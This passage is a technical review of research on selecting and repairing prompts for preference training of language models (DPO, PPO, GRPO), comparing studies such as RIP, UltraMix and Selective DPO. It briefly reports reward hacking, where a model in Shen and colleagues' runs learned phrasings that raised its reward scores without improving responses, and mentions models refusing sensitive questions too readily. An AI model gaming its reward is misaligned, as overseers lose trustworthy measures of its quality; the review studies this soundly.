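This explanation is easy to test because Djuhera and colleagues published their ratings and reward scores. The order check removes every pair with a negative gap. If the explanation is correct, clear prompts should have larger average gaps than less clear ones before the check, but that difference should shrink or reverse among the pairs that pass.

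Even if clear prompts widened the reward gap, they wouldn't necessarily be better for training. Djuhera and colleagues argue that large reward gaps give DPO a stronger signal, but the margin in the DPO loss starts at 0 for every pair, whatever its reward gap.

Experiments suggest that medium gaps work best. He and colleagues compared datasets of similar size with gaps of 1 point, 2 to 3 points, and 4 or more. The medium gaps beat the small ones by an average of 1.3 points and the large ones by 5.4. When the gap is small, the scorer may have put the responses in the wrong order. When it is large, the rejected response may be so bad that the model learns little from avoiding it.

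Yu and colleagues found something similar on WildChat. Their average validation score was 0.1831 without a filter, 0.1854 with the half of the prompts that had the smallest gaps, and 0.1799 with the half that had the largest. Keeping only the quarter with the smallest gaps gave 0.1841, a little worse than keeping half, though that run had less data.

### The comparison in the UltraMix paper

Djuhera and colleagues tested "RIP-style" filtering against UltraMix and concluded that reward signals alone are not enough. Their comparison has serious problems. The first is that they describe RIP as filtering data by "maximizing reward differences", but RIP keeps pairs with small differences. If their filter works as described, it kept the pairs that RIP is designed to discard.

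The table below gives their averages over the 14 benchmarks, with the earlier results for unfiltered TuluDPO and the 170,000-pair version of UltraMix.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| RIP-style filter only | 54.00 | 59.56 |
| RIP-style filter plus UltraMix's quality filter | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
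| UltraMix, final version | 56.04 | 62.05 |

All 28 scores for the combined filter, 14 for each model, match those for the 170,000-pair version to two decimal places. The two sets must come from the same trained models or from a copying error, so they can't show what RIP adds to a quality filter.

Qwen's results with the RIP-style filter alone almost match those with unfiltered TuluDPO. Six of the 14 scores are identical, and the rest differ by at most 0.03. Training on a substantially different set of pairs would normally change the scores much more, as the order check did by raising Qwen's average 0.9 points. Either the filter removed almost nothing or the column contains the wrong numbers.

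Only Llama's results with the RIP-style filter look like they came from a separate run. Their average is within 0.04 points of TuluDPO's, so even taken at face value, they show no overall harm from the filter. But TruthfulQA rose by 4.9 points and BBH by 3.5, close to the gains of 4.5 and 3.5 from the order check alone. This similarity is expected, because the filter keeps only pairs with large positive gaps, and all of those pairs also pass the order check.

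If that is what the filter did, the result slightly favours RIP's actual rule. Llama averaged 54.94 with the order check, which keeps positive gaps of any size, and 54.00 with the RIP-style filter. Removing the smaller positive gaps would then have lowered the average by almost a point, although one pair of runs with different amounts of data is weak evidence. A proper test would apply RIP's three criteria to TuluDPO in the right direction, compare the result with training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and use benchmarks scored by a model judge as well as benchmarks with fixed answers.

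## Is a hard prompt a bad prompt?

RIP treats low scores and a wide spread of scores as signs of a poor prompt, but a clear prompt that is too hard for the model produces both. Suppose a model answers each of these prompts five times and a judge scores the responses from 0 to 9:

- "How many ways are there to cover a 6 × 6 board with dominoes?"
- "Should I do it before or after the meeting?"

The first prompt is clear and the answer is 6,728, but a small model will usually miscount. Of five attempts, one is right and scores 8, and the other four score 3, 3, 2 and 2. Nobody can answer the second prompt without knowing what "it" is. One response asks and scores 8, while the other four guess and get the same low scores as the wrong answers to the first prompt. Both prompts have a mean of 3.6, a gap of 6 between best and worst, and a variance of 5.04, so a filter that uses only the scores has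 to treat them alike.

But the two prompts need different treatment. The user could fix the meeting prompt by adding one sentence. Without that sentence, a stronger model might learn to ask what "it" means every time, but it still couldn't answer the question. The domino prompt is already complete, and a stronger model would solve it every time.

### Training without the hardest prompts

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) had the model they were about to train answer each of the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts ten times, and scored the responses with the Skywork reward model. They considered a prompt harder if its average score was lower. They then made preference pairs from the best and worst of five responses and trained with DPO.

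Their first experiment compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is an average over three samples.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
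| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Training on the hardest prompts still improved every model compared with no preference training. Llama gained nearly as much as it did from easier prompts. The two weaker models gained less, with Tulu getting about half the gain it got from easier prompts and Mistral three-quarters.

When the alternative is a full dataset, hard prompts seem to do some harm. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping only the easiest 30% beat both the full data and a random 30%:

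| Model and benchmark | All prompts | Random 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Tulu, Arena-Hard | 38.8 | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The AlpacaEval 2 gains are probably slightly inflated, because 30% was the share that scored best on that same benchmark among the several tried. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full data are 1.3 and 1.9 points. The AlpacaEval 2 result on Tulu also held with two other reward models, with gains of 2.5 and 3.1 points.

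One possible explanation is that even the best of five responses to a hard prompt is poor. To test this, Xiao and colleagues picked the chosen response for the hardest prompts from 20 attempts instead of 5, or took it from the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Neither change improved meaningfully on the full data's score of 34.4, and one version with the larger model's responses fell to 26.1. They conclude that the limit is the model's capacity. But both changes improve only the chosen response, which widens the reward gap. He and colleagues found that pairs with large gaps train a model worse, so the changes might have worked if Xiao and colleagues had also used better rejected responses.

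### Difficulty or quality?

Xiao and colleagues use the average score of ten responses to measure a prompt's difficulty, while Yu and colleagues' method, RIP, treats the lowest score among 64 responses as a sign of the prompt's quality. A prompt that scores very low on one measure will often score low on the other, and both methods keep the prompts that the model already answers well. The success of RIP and of the easiest 30% therefore doesn't show whether the discarded prompts were unclear or just hard.

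Low scores on UltraFeedback may mostly mean that a prompt is hard, which a better model can overcome, while low scores on WildChat may often mean that something is missing from the prompt. On UltraFeedback, whose prompts come from curated datasets, the disadvantage of low-scoring prompts nearly vanished for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On WildChat, where many prompts are nonsense, RIP helped the same model a lot and a 70B model even more. This comparison is only a hint, because RIP also selects for length, and the Llama experiment on UltraFeedback didn't test a filter as strict as the easiest 30%.

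Mean reward shares another weakness with RIP. Both compare reward scores across prompts, which may not be valid. Xiao and colleagues checked whether a second reward model, ArmoRM, would rank the prompts similarly. The rank correlation was 0.72. Each model placed roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quarter, and about 9,400 of these were the same, an overlap of roughly 61%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The ranking is therefore not specific to one reward model, though two reward models can share a bias, such as one toward prompts that draw long responses.

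### What a judge means by "hard"

A model judge can also rate a prompt's difficulty by reading it. Djuhera and colleagues define this rating as an estimate of the prompt's cognitive demand. Unlike a failure rate, it doesn't depend on which model will answer, and the two measures can give opposite results.

The request "Explain why Mercury's orbit was a problem for Newton's theory and how general relativity solved it" requires knowledge of physics, so a judge would probably rate it as hard. But many textbooks contain the answer, and a modest model can give a decent one nearly every time. By contrast, "62944725+438869736559012=?" requires only primary-school arithmetic, but models without a calculator often get such sums wrong.

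This helps explain the earlier finding that reward scores rise with rated difficulty in Djuhera and colleagues' data. Many responses in those datasets came from strong models, which can handle demanding subjects. Where this pattern holds, a filter that keeps the "easiest" prompts by mean reward will keep many that a judge rates as hard.

Xiao and colleagues report the reverse pattern. They had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 of their prompts, 200 from each quarter, on a scale from 1 to 10, and sorted the ratings into four equal bins. The bins matched the quarters in more than 85% of cases, and the prompts rated hard had low rewards. The direction is plausible, since all their responses came from one small model, but the closeness of the match is surprising. ArmoRM agreed with Skywork on only 61% of the hardest quarter, although both score actual responses. It would be odd if GPT-4o could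 predict Skywork's ranking from prompts better than another reward model could from responses.

Djuhera and colleagues also conclude that more challenging prompts produce stronger alignment. They infer this from the make-up of popular datasets, in which a judge rated most prompts "medium" or "hard", but a dataset's make-up can't show which of its prompts improved alignment. So their conclusion doesn't contradict the training runs of Xiao and colleagues, who recommend easy prompts.

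Both papers cover UltraFeedback, so their measurements could be combined to separate hard prompts from unclear ones. One could split the prompts with low mean rewards by their published clarity ratings and train a model on each group. If only the model trained on the unclear group performed poorly, that would indicate that difficulty alone doesn't make a prompt bad for training.

### Difficult pairs

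Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of preference pairs instead of prompts. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and calculated each model's DPO loss on the half it hadn't seen. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. A model that has learned nothing about a pair has a loss of 0.69, as derived earlier. A higher loss means that a model trained on other pairs in the dataset leans towards the rejected response.

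Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. With ArmoRM as the judge, all four did better when the team left out the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs. In standard benchmark runs on UltraFeedback, their method, Selective DPO, trained on the easier half. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. They took the ordinary DPO scores from another team's paper, so part of these larger gains may come from different training settings.

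A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong, so the method may just be removing bad labels. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, which didn't help. That result doesn't rule out wrong labels as a large part of the problem, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong.

Their examples suggest that some difficult pairs have good labels and others have bad ones. The sum quoted above comes from a pair at about the 60% mark, where Mistral-7B's performance began to decline, and the chosen response has the correct total. A request to translate a Japanese sentence into Filipino sits at the same level. Both prompts are hard but clearly written, and both pairs have good labels. However, one of the three most difficult pairs has a request to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response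 punctuates it, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of the Alaskan coast. The prompt is fine, and a new label would make the pair useful.

None of the three high-difficulty examples is there because the user's request was vague. Three examples are too few to show how common vague prompts are, but they do show that a filter that removes difficult pairs can discard clear requests with checkable answers. Discarding them may weaken a model's mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 30.4 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after ordinary DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6. Gao and colleagues blame the loss of mathematical examples and also a change in format, since the model often gave the right answer in conversational prose that the test didn't count as correct. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points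 on the same test.

### A reason to keep low-scoring prompts

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, made the opposite recommendation for its own models. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model keeps writing new responses during training and learns from their scores. They had a million prompts and collected five million more, but adding all the new ones didn't improve the model.

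To find out why, Shen and colleagues looked at the scores. Their reward model compares a response with a reference, which is a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and, for other tasks, the best of several earlier responses. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. On about 90% of the new prompts, the model being trained scored above 0.5, apparently beating a reference that was supposed to be very good. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference. The model had learned phrasings that raise the score without improving the response, which is known as reward hacking. The problem was worst where scores were highest.

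So the researchers kept the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added them to the original million. Since 90% of the prompts scored above 0.5, these are roughly the prompts on which the model failed to beat the reference. With the added prompts, the average score of a model with about 150 billion parameters rose from 34.0 to 35.1 on ByteDance's harder test set. Keeping the lowest 20% or 50% made a smaller model worse, which fits the idea that higher-scoring prompts were harmful.

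The gain is about one point on private tests, and it comes from adding selected prompts to a large existing dataset, so it doesn't mean that the hardest tenth would make a good training set by itself. The two studies also define "hard" differently. Xiao and colleagues call a prompt hard when responses to it score poorly, while Shen and colleagues call it hard when responses score poorly relative to a reference for the same prompt. A vague question to which both the response and the reference are mediocre would count as hard in both studies, but a difficult question that the model answers a little better than the reference would count as hard only in the first.

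### Does a stronger model change the answer?

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Training | Best share to keep | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Mean reward of 10 responses | DPO | Easiest 30% | Disadvantage of hard prompts nearly gone on a stronger model of the same size |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss on unseen pairs | DPO | Easiest 50–81% | Best share grows with size |
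| Shen and colleagues | Score against a reference | PPO | Hardest 10% of new prompts | Similar gains at 25 and 150 billion parameters |

The clearest evidence on model size comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, ordered from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters (3B), 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs, but even the largest did better without the hardest fifth. The 7B model also did somewhat worse when the pairs were ordered by their difficulty for a 3B model instead of their difficulty for the 7B model itself, as one would expect if difficulty depends on the model.

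How useful hard prompts are depends on a model's training as well as its size. The Tulu and Llama models in the first study both have 8 billion parameters and come from the same base model, but their later training differed, and that was enough to change how much hard prompts helped.

The first two studies support the idea that small models should avoid hard prompts, but the third is only weak support for the idea that very large models should seek them out. Shen and colleagues prefer low-scoring prompts mainly as protection against reward hacking, a risk that depends on the reward model and on how long training lasts. With their selected prompts, performance matched the baseline for the first 2,000 steps and pulled ahead only later, when the baseline had stopped improving. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the model less opportunity to exploit the scorer, since nobody scores new responses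 during training.

### When a program can check the answer

For mathematics and code, a developer can often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether each answer is right. The model attempts each prompt several times, and each attempt gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Developers who train this way often drop prompts that the model always solves or never solves, because the model can't learn from comparing attempts that all have the same score.

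If the pass rate is p, the average score is p. A correct attempt is 1 − p above the average and an incorrect one is p below it, so the variance of the scores is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If correct attempts score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, the variance of the scores is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0 at a pass rate of 0 or 1. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, each attempt pushes the model in proportion to its score minus the group's average. With four correct attempts out of eight, the correct ones get +0.5 and the incorrect ones −0.5. With eight correct or eight incorrect, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which strengthens the push from groups that are mostly correct or mostly incorrect but has no effect when all the scores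 are equal.

RIP's two score tests would make nearly the opposite selection. Ignoring length, and treating 1 as a high score and 0 as a low one, the outcomes are:

| Pass rate | Variance | Reinforcement learning with a checker | RIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Drop, no signal | Drop, worst response scores too low |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Keep | Drop, gap too large |
| 1 | 0 | Drop, no signal | Keep |

Both choices make sense in their own setting. When a program checks the responses, a spread of scores means that the model can solve the problem but not reliably, and its correct responses are examples it can learn from. A spread in a reward model's scores may instead mean that the model guessed at what the user meant or that one response out of 64 was nonsense. Prompts that the model always answers acceptably are also still useful with a reward model, because the responses differ in clarity, detail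 and tone, which a pass-or-fail check ignores.

The two kinds of training also differ when the model gets every answer to a prompt wrong. If all eight answers to the domino problem are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to the update in GRPO with a checker and only wastes computing. A reward model, however, will nearly always score one wrong answer above another. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and at the start of training it gives that pair as much weight as any other. This could be one reason hard prompts lowered scores in the DPO experiments rather than just failing to raise them.

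Dropping a prompt because of its pass rate should also be temporary. A model that solves a prompt 2% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 85% of the time (0.98⁸), so the prompt will usually look unsolvable. Later in training, the same prompt may have a 30% pass rate and be among the most useful. Training doesn't raise the pass rate in this way when a prompt is missing information.

Even a pass rate of 0.5 doesn't prove that a prompt is clear. Suppose the question is "What is log 100?" and the stored answer is 2. A model might assume base 10 in half of its attempts and answer 2, then assume the natural logarithm in the rest and answer about 4.61. The variance of its pass/fail results is the highest possible, but training on this prompt teaches the model which base the author meant and doesn't improve its mathematics.

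Shen and colleagues used both kinds of scoring in the same training runs, and their results fit this contrast. Test results improved throughout training on tasks scored by a program. On tasks scored by a reward model, they improved until about step 2,800 when the model had a correct answer to compare against, and only until about step 2,100 when it didn't. Selecting low-scoring prompts tended to keep mathematics and logic prompts whose responses differed widely in wording, but creative writing and role play prompts whose responses were similar. Wording is only a rough stand-in for quality, and putting the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back still helped slightly. Shen and colleagues take this to mean that the damage came from the creative prompts with widely differing responses, which were also scored without a correct answer.

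## What is lost by removing poor prompts, and what can be done instead?

People often send vague requests, so a model trained only on clear prompts may handle vague ones worse. Filtering may also remove prompts that the model needs for other reasons, such as learning when to refuse. These objections are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them.

### Vague requests

A direct test would train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare them on unclear prompts. None of the filtering studies did this, and no other published study seems to have done it either.

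Other research shows that models struggle with unclear requests, but it doesn't show that filtering causes this. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) tested code models on ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of standard programming problems. Every model solved fewer problems than with the original descriptions, and the paper recommends fine-tuning on unclear data. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models ask for clarification too rarely as a conversation gets longer.

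The design of *AM-Bench* (2026) would suit a test of filtering. It gives AI agents requests in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing, and compares the results with those for the complete request. If filtering makes a model worse at vague requests, performance on these requests should drop more for a model trained on filtered data than for one trained on unfiltered data.

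Even if models need vague prompts, keeping them with ordinary labels may train models to handle them badly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who see only the model's next reply prefer a complete answer based on a guess at the user's meaning to a clarifying question. In the lighthouse example, the lowest-scoring response asked for clarification, so DPO on that pair would have made the model less likely to ask. Deleting the prompt avoids that problem, so how much is lost by deleting vague prompts depends on whether their labels favor responses that handle them well.

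### Are the benchmarks too similar to the filtered data?

Filtering might also raise scores by making the training prompts more like the demanding ones in Arena-Hard and WildBench. That would explain why text-based filtering of WildChat raised scores on those two benchmarks but not on AlpacaEval 2.

RIP's results fit this explanation less well, because the largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2. That benchmark contributed prompts to the pool in which Malaviya and colleagues found that about half needed more context. But the judge isn't told what the user wanted either, so a higher score on a vague prompt may only mean that the response reads better.

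The choice of judge may be a bigger problem than the choice of test prompts. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat prompts with and without RIP, using 5,000 pairs each time, which makes the comparison fair. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, RIP raised scores by 8.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.4 on Arena-Hard. When the newer GPT-4o judged them, RIP raised scores by only 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered them by 0.9 on Arena-Hard.

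### Unsafe prompts

To find unsafe prompts in WildChat, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct each answer every prompt three times. They counted a prompt as unsafe if any of the six responses was a refusal for safety reasons. By this definition, 12.27% of the original prompts were unsafe, compared with none of the prompts that RIP kept.

This definition of unsafe is broad. If each response to a harmless but sensitive question has an independent 5% chance of being a refusal, the prompt has a 26% chance of counting as unsafe (1 − 0.95⁶). So the 12.27% probably includes some legitimate questions about topics like medicine or crime, which a model should learn to answer.

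RIP removes unsafe prompts because refusals are short and tend to get low reward scores. Filtering by the rejected response's length alone, or by its score alone, cut the share of unsafe prompts to 0.04% or less, while filtering by the reward gap cut it only to 8.07%.

Filtering out unsafe prompts could improve or harm safety. If the chosen response is a fuller, harmful answer and the rejected one is a refusal, training on the pair would teach the model to comply, so deleting it would help. But filtering also removes any pairs that would teach the model to refuse well, or to answer sensitive questions it refuses too readily. Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering might improve safety, but they leave safety tests to future work, and their reward had no explicit safety criteria. A developer could instead keep the unsafe prompts and use a reward model built for safety to choose between the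 responses.

### Language and writing skill

Little research has tested whether filters discriminate by language, dialect or writing skill. Yu and colleagues excluded non-English prompts before applying RIP, so their results don't cover other languages. RIP also sets a minimum length for rejected responses, apparently measured in characters. That minimum would probably transfer badly to Chinese, which needs far fewer characters than English to convey the same information.

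Some evidence links a prompt's grammar to the responses it gets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, found that structural features of UltraFeedback's prompts were negatively associated with response quality, even after controlling for prompt length. This could mean that phrasing affects whether a prompt passes a response-based filter, or that people phrase different tasks differently. The study didn't compare groups of writers, and the seven datasets in its detailed analysis were all in English.

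A single threshold can remove far more prompts from one group than from another. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A threshold that keeps 50% of the first group's prompts keeps only 31% of the second's. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues noticed this effect when they applied one RIP threshold to all their prompts, because the distribution of scores differed between topics. They avoided it by comparing prompts only with others generated from the same examples.

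The same could happen to people who write in a second language or a dialect. To test this, researchers could write each request in two versions, one in standard English and one with typical second-language errors, and compare how often each version passes. If "capital france" fails and "What is the capital of France?" passes, the filter is rejecting the prompt because of how it is written.

### Rewriting prompts

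Researchers have directly compared two alternatives with deletion: rewriting poor prompts and replacing them with synthetic ones.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) is the best test of rewriting prompts. The model to be trained wrote two responses to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. If ArmoRM scored either response below 0.13, GPT-4o rated the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, explained the faults, and rewrote it. The model then answered the new prompt, and the process repeated up to three times.

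They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the results and on several alternatives. The table gives win rates, including on Evol-Instruct, a test of complex instructions.

| Training data | MT-Bench | Evol-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 39.7 | 33.3 | 11.90 |
| Original prompts, filtered by reward | 34.1 | 28.0 | 9.00 |
| Original prompts, filtered by RIP | 29.7 | 23.9 | 8.63 |
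| Rewritten prompts | 47.8 | 35.8 | 18.78 |
| Rewritten prompts, filtered by reward | 31.6 | 31.2 | 10.09 |

Rewriting prompts beat both filters by a wide margin, and the filters did worse than leaving the data alone. The last row suggests that much of the drop came from having less data, since filtering the rewritten prompts also removed most of their advantage on AlpacaEval 2.

RIP may also have been tested under unfavourable conditions. UltraFeedback contains less nonsense than WildChat, and two responses to a prompt provide less information about it than 64 do. In Yu and colleagues' validation runs, RIP's gain was 0.0067 with 64 responses per prompt and 0.0039 with eight.

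It isn't clear that rewriting works by repairing poor prompts. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every prompt once, good or bad, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 19.54, slightly above the 18.78 from selective rewriting. Across prompts, improvements in specificity and completeness had almost no correlation with improvements in reward, and the strongest correlation for any criterion was below 0.1.

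Their description is also unclear about how many prompts they rewrote. One passage places the threshold of 0.13 at about the top 30% of reward scores, so at least 70% of the prompts had a response below it. Another says the threshold selects about 30% of the prompts for rewriting. If the first is right, rewriting changed most of the dataset.

The gain was also smaller with other models. On Mistral-7B, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.95 to 14.60. On Llama, when a different reward model labelled the pairs, the score rose from 11.71 to 13.86.

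Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task. The rest may move the data away from what users ask, though their labels aren't necessarily bad, because the model wrote new responses to the new request. A rewriter also can't recover information that the user never gave. To clarify "Should I do it before or after the meeting?", GPT-4o has to invent what "it" is. Training then uses the invented question, so the trained model still gets no practice with the vague one.

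Using GPT-4o for feedback and revision is cheap, at least at this scale. Lee and colleagues report a cost of about $0.0026 per prompt, so a single pass over all 32,000 prompts would cost about $83.

Another option is to rewrite the request when someone uses the model. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed ChatGPT prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had it revise each prompt to encourage what people liked. They trained a small model on about 14,000 of these revisions. When the small model rewrote prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo, the new responses' win rate was 22 percentage points higher than the old responses', averaged over four test sets. This method helps with vague requests without changing the training data, but it can go wrong. For example, when a user asked for a summary of a passage, the small model tended to alter the passage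 too.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting prompts to improve training data. Llama-13B fine-tuned on 1,000 rewritten prompts with new responses beat the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 originals by 36.5 points. This was supervised fine-tuning, though, and they didn't compare rewriting with deleting the worst prompts.

### Replacing prompts with synthetic ones

Yu and colleagues used RIP to create prompts as well as select them. Their method, Self-RIP, shows the model eight prompts that passed the filter, asks it to write more, and then filters the new ones. The simpler Self-Instruct method draws its examples from unfiltered WildChat prompts.

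| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat with RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Self-Instruct, then RIP | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Self-RIP without the final filter | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Self-RIP | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

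(One of the paper's tables gives 40.0 for Self-Instruct on WildBench, but the others give 41.0.)

Self-RIP used four times as many prompts as plain RIP. It scored 2.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, but 1.0 lower on Arena-Hard and 3.1 lower on WildBench. Its final filter raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.6 points and lowered the other two. Synthetic prompts aren't a clear improvement on deletion here, and they don't restore the kinds of prompts that deletion removed. If RIP has discarded every unsafe prompt and most requests for short answers, the model won't write many more of them from the remaining prompts it uses as examples.

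The Self-Instruct results also suggest that RIP's benefit may not be proportional to the number of bad prompts it removes. For synthetic prompts, Yu and colleagues list only the thresholds for the rejected response's length and score. About 34% of WildChat's prompts passed those two tests, compared with 81% of the Self-Instruct prompts, yet training on the two unfiltered sets gave nearly the same scores. Filtering raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by about nine points in both cases. A minority of very poor pairs may cause most of the harm, in which case repairing those pairs might work as well as replacing the whole set of prompts.

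CoT-Self-Instruct has a clearer advantage over deletion. A language model reads two example prompts from the same category, such as storytelling or programming, lists what they have in common, plans a new prompt, and writes it. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs for each kind of prompt, then averaged the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from both judges:

| Training prompts | Average without RIP | Average with RIP |
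|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Even without a final filter, CoT-Self-Instruct beat WildChat prompts filtered with RIP by 3.2 points on average, and it scored higher on both benchmarks with both judges. The planning step seems to matter, since ordinary Self-Instruct did worse than filtered WildChat. But the examples for CoT-Self-Instruct were WildChat prompts that had passed RIP, so the result supports adding synthetic prompts after deletion more than avoiding deletion. Both benchmarks also rely on model judges, so the result provides little evidence about vague requests or safety.

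### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Deletion gives a pair a weight of zero. A milder method is to multiply its DPO loss by some number between 0 and 1, or to replace the all-or-nothing label with the share of annotators who chose each response. If that share is p for the first response, and m is the first response's margin over the second, the loss becomes:

−p · log σ(βm) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βm)

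As in the earlier email example, the push on the margin starts at β(p − 0.5) and stops once σ(βm) = p. The initial push is 0.5β when four annotators agree, 0.25β when they split 3–1, and 0 when they split 2–2. A 3–1 split therefore teaches the model a mild preference, whereas an ordinary label would keep increasing the margin. This reflects the annotators' disagreement more accurately, but it requires several judgements per pair, which many datasets don't have.

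Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on softer labels. One of their training methods, SPA, softens the labels of pairs with small reward gaps, while a similar method keeps ordinary labels. After three rounds on the original prompts, each method did better on three of the six measures. Neither method weights pairs by prompt quality, and no published study seems to have compared such weighting with deleting poor prompts.

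### Adding the missing context

A developer can also add the missing details before anyone labels the pair. In the example of the late-delivery email, specifying the tone made the average training signal five times as strong.

The added details must also be in the prompts used to train the model. Suppose 60% of annotators are told that the user wants a formal email and 40% are told that the user wants a casual one, but the training data contains only the original prompt. The formal email is then preferred with probability 0.58, the same as without the details. If the training prompts include the details, the same two emails make two useful pairs with opposite labels, one for each tone.

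Pitis and colleagues built their dataset in this way, and Malaviya and colleagues added context when evaluating models, but neither team compared adding context with deleting the vague prompts. Someone also has to choose realistic details. If every added context specifies a formal tone, the model may learn that users always want one.

### Teaching the model to ask

The remaining alternative is to use vague prompts as training data. Zhang, Knox and Choi label a clarifying question by what happens after the user replies. Suppose three users ask "When did Dune come out?" and one means the novel (1965), another David Lynch's film (1984), and the third Denis Villeneuve's film (2021). If the model answers "2021", it satisfies only one of them. If it asks which version they mean, it can satisfy all three, so the question becomes the chosen response. An irrelevant question would leave the model guessing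 and satisfy only one user, the same as the direct answer. The method breaks such ties in favor of the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

The researchers simulated the users with models and took the intended answers from datasets in which several people had answered the same questions. They trained three small models with DPO and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The F1 scores measure, from 0 to 100, how well the model's answers match those the users expected.

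| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, no DPO | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model picks the better question | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, simulated replies decide the better question | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, simulated replies | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels based on later turns beat those from an ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. This supports the researchers' suspicion that judging a single reply undervalues good questions.

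The models were much less successful at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. Those that could choose asked about 56–61% of the time and lost most of the advantage. Llama 2's decisions matched human judgements of whether the original question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate.

Surprisingly, always asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, which needed no clarification, from 25.4 to 38.3. GPT-4 played the user and knew the expected answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still have given hints, so part of the gain may not carry over to real users.

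The method also requires a record of what each user meant, which ordinary chat logs don't contain. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) gets around this by starting with a precise prompt and having a model remove details while keeping the intent. A simulated user keeps the precise version and answers the agent's questions from it. A developer could therefore replace vague prompts whose meaning is unknown with ones made this way. No published study seems to have compared either way of teaching clarification with simply deleting vague prompts.
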